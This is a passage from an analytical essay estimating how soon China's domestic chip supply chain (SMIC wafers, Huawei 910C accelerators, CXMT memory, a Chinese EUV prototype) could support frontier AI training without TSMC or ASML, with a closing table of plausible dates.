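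The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how close it came, and phone processors use part of that capacity. But a small number of wafers can produce many accelerators. If 80 large dies fit on a wafer and 40 per cent of them work, each wafer yields 32 good dies, enough for 16 of Huawei's 910C accelerators, which use two dies each. At that rate, 5,000 wafers a month would give Huawei nearly a million 910Cs a year.

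These factories still leave China dependent on ASML, because they use its DUV machines, which need spare parts and maintenance. US lawmakers have already considered restricting that service. SMIC was testing a DUV machine from the Chinese company Yuliangsheng in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Getting a new lithography machine to work reliably in a factory usually takes years, especially if it has to line up several passes within a few nanometres.

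### Memory may be the tighter limit

Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei stockpiled HBM, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million stacks. That would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, but once Huawei has used up the stacks, it will need another source.

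The most likely source of Chinese HBM is CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory. SemiAnalysis thought it could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 910Cs, or 195,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would use its own HBM in its next chips, but didn't say how much it could make or who would manufacture it. Chinese memory makers also have to catch up with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which keep releasing faster generations.

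Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, which together perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. The system is faster than Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but uses around four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so getting enough of it may be easier than getting the memory for five times as many chips.

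Software is another difficulty. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training. Huawei has had more success with its own models, including one with 718 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that it trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Large-scale training without Nvidia is therefore possible, but it seems to take more engineering than most Chinese developers would like.

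### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make one by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

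Precise mirrors were reportedly the main obstacle. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines. Those parts may be good enough for a prototype, but they won't supply a production line. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines did not reach the market in volume until 2019. China could well be faster, since it knows the method works and has people who have done it before. But if a Chinese machine prints its first working chip in 2028, factories probably couldn't depend on such machines for several more years.

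### What a Chinese supply chain would change

The five frontier developers could not easily switch to Huawei if TSMC stopped supplying them. The US government warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break its export rules. Huawei also has few chips to spare. Bloomberg reported that summer that Huawei was offering buyers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand older chips.

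A Chinese supply chain would weaken the leverage less directly. If TSMC tried to slow dangerous AI development by halting accelerator production, developers with SMIC-made chips could keep expanding. Carlsmith's worry about careless actors would then apply to a whole country. The US government might also refuse to support a halt for fear of losing its lead. Today a halt would leave Chinese developers with about 5 per cent of the world's compute and a small domestic supply, so they would take a long time to catch up. As China's chip factories improve, it will become harder to persuade Washington to accept that risk.

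### When could China train frontier models without TSMC or ASML?

The answer depends on what counts as frontier training. At 34 per cent utilisation, 195,000 H100-equivalents could carry out 10²⁷ operations in about six months, ten times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. A year's worth of chips that use only Chinese memory could therefore support a large training run, perhaps as early as 2027, if one developer got all of them and the software worked as well as Nvidia's.

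But a frontier developer also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To give one Chinese developer as much computing power, Huawei would need to make about 1.5 million 910Cs, using roughly 95,000 wafers and 12 million stacks of HBM. SMIC could supply the wafers by setting aside 8,000 a month for a year, but CXMT would take six years to make the HBM at the rate SemiAnalysis expected for 2026.

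Suppose CXMT triples its output every year, from 2 million stacks in 2026 to 6 million in 2027 and 18 million in 2028. Its cumulative output would reach 12 million stacks in the first half of 2028. If the developer received only a quarter of the memory, it wouldn't have 12 million stacks until about the middle of 2029. Better chips could shorten the wait by getting more work out of each stack. But if Anthropic's compute also tripled each year, it would be more than ten times its 2025 level by the first half of 2028 and about forty times by the middle of 2029.

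Huawei itself expects its Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028, to perform about 4 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. That is roughly twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 but slightly slower than the chips Nvidia was already selling in 2025.

The next table gives the earliest dates that seem plausible, if nothing goes badly wrong, for a supply chain large enough to equip a developer as large as Anthropic was in 2025.

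| What China must have in volume production | Last known position | Plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| AI dies from SMIC instead of TSMC | In production, with about 40 per cent of dies working in early 2025 | 2026 to 2027 |
| Enough domestic HBM | About 2 million stacks expected in 2026 | 2028 to 2029 |
| DUV machines that can replace ASML's for 7-nanometre chips | SMIC testing a first machine in 2025 | Around 2030 |
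| EUV machines | Prototype without working chips in 2025 | First chips 2028 to 2030; volume production in the early to mid-2030s |

China could therefore do without TSMC several years before it could do without ASML. By about 2029 it might have enough domestic chips and memory for a developer of that size, as long as SMIC could keep its existing ASML machines running. If China lost access to parts and maintenance for those machines, the date would move to 2030 or later. China would probably need EUV to keep up with developers that use TSMC's newest chips, so a fully competitive Chinese supply chain is more likely to arrive in the mid-2030s.
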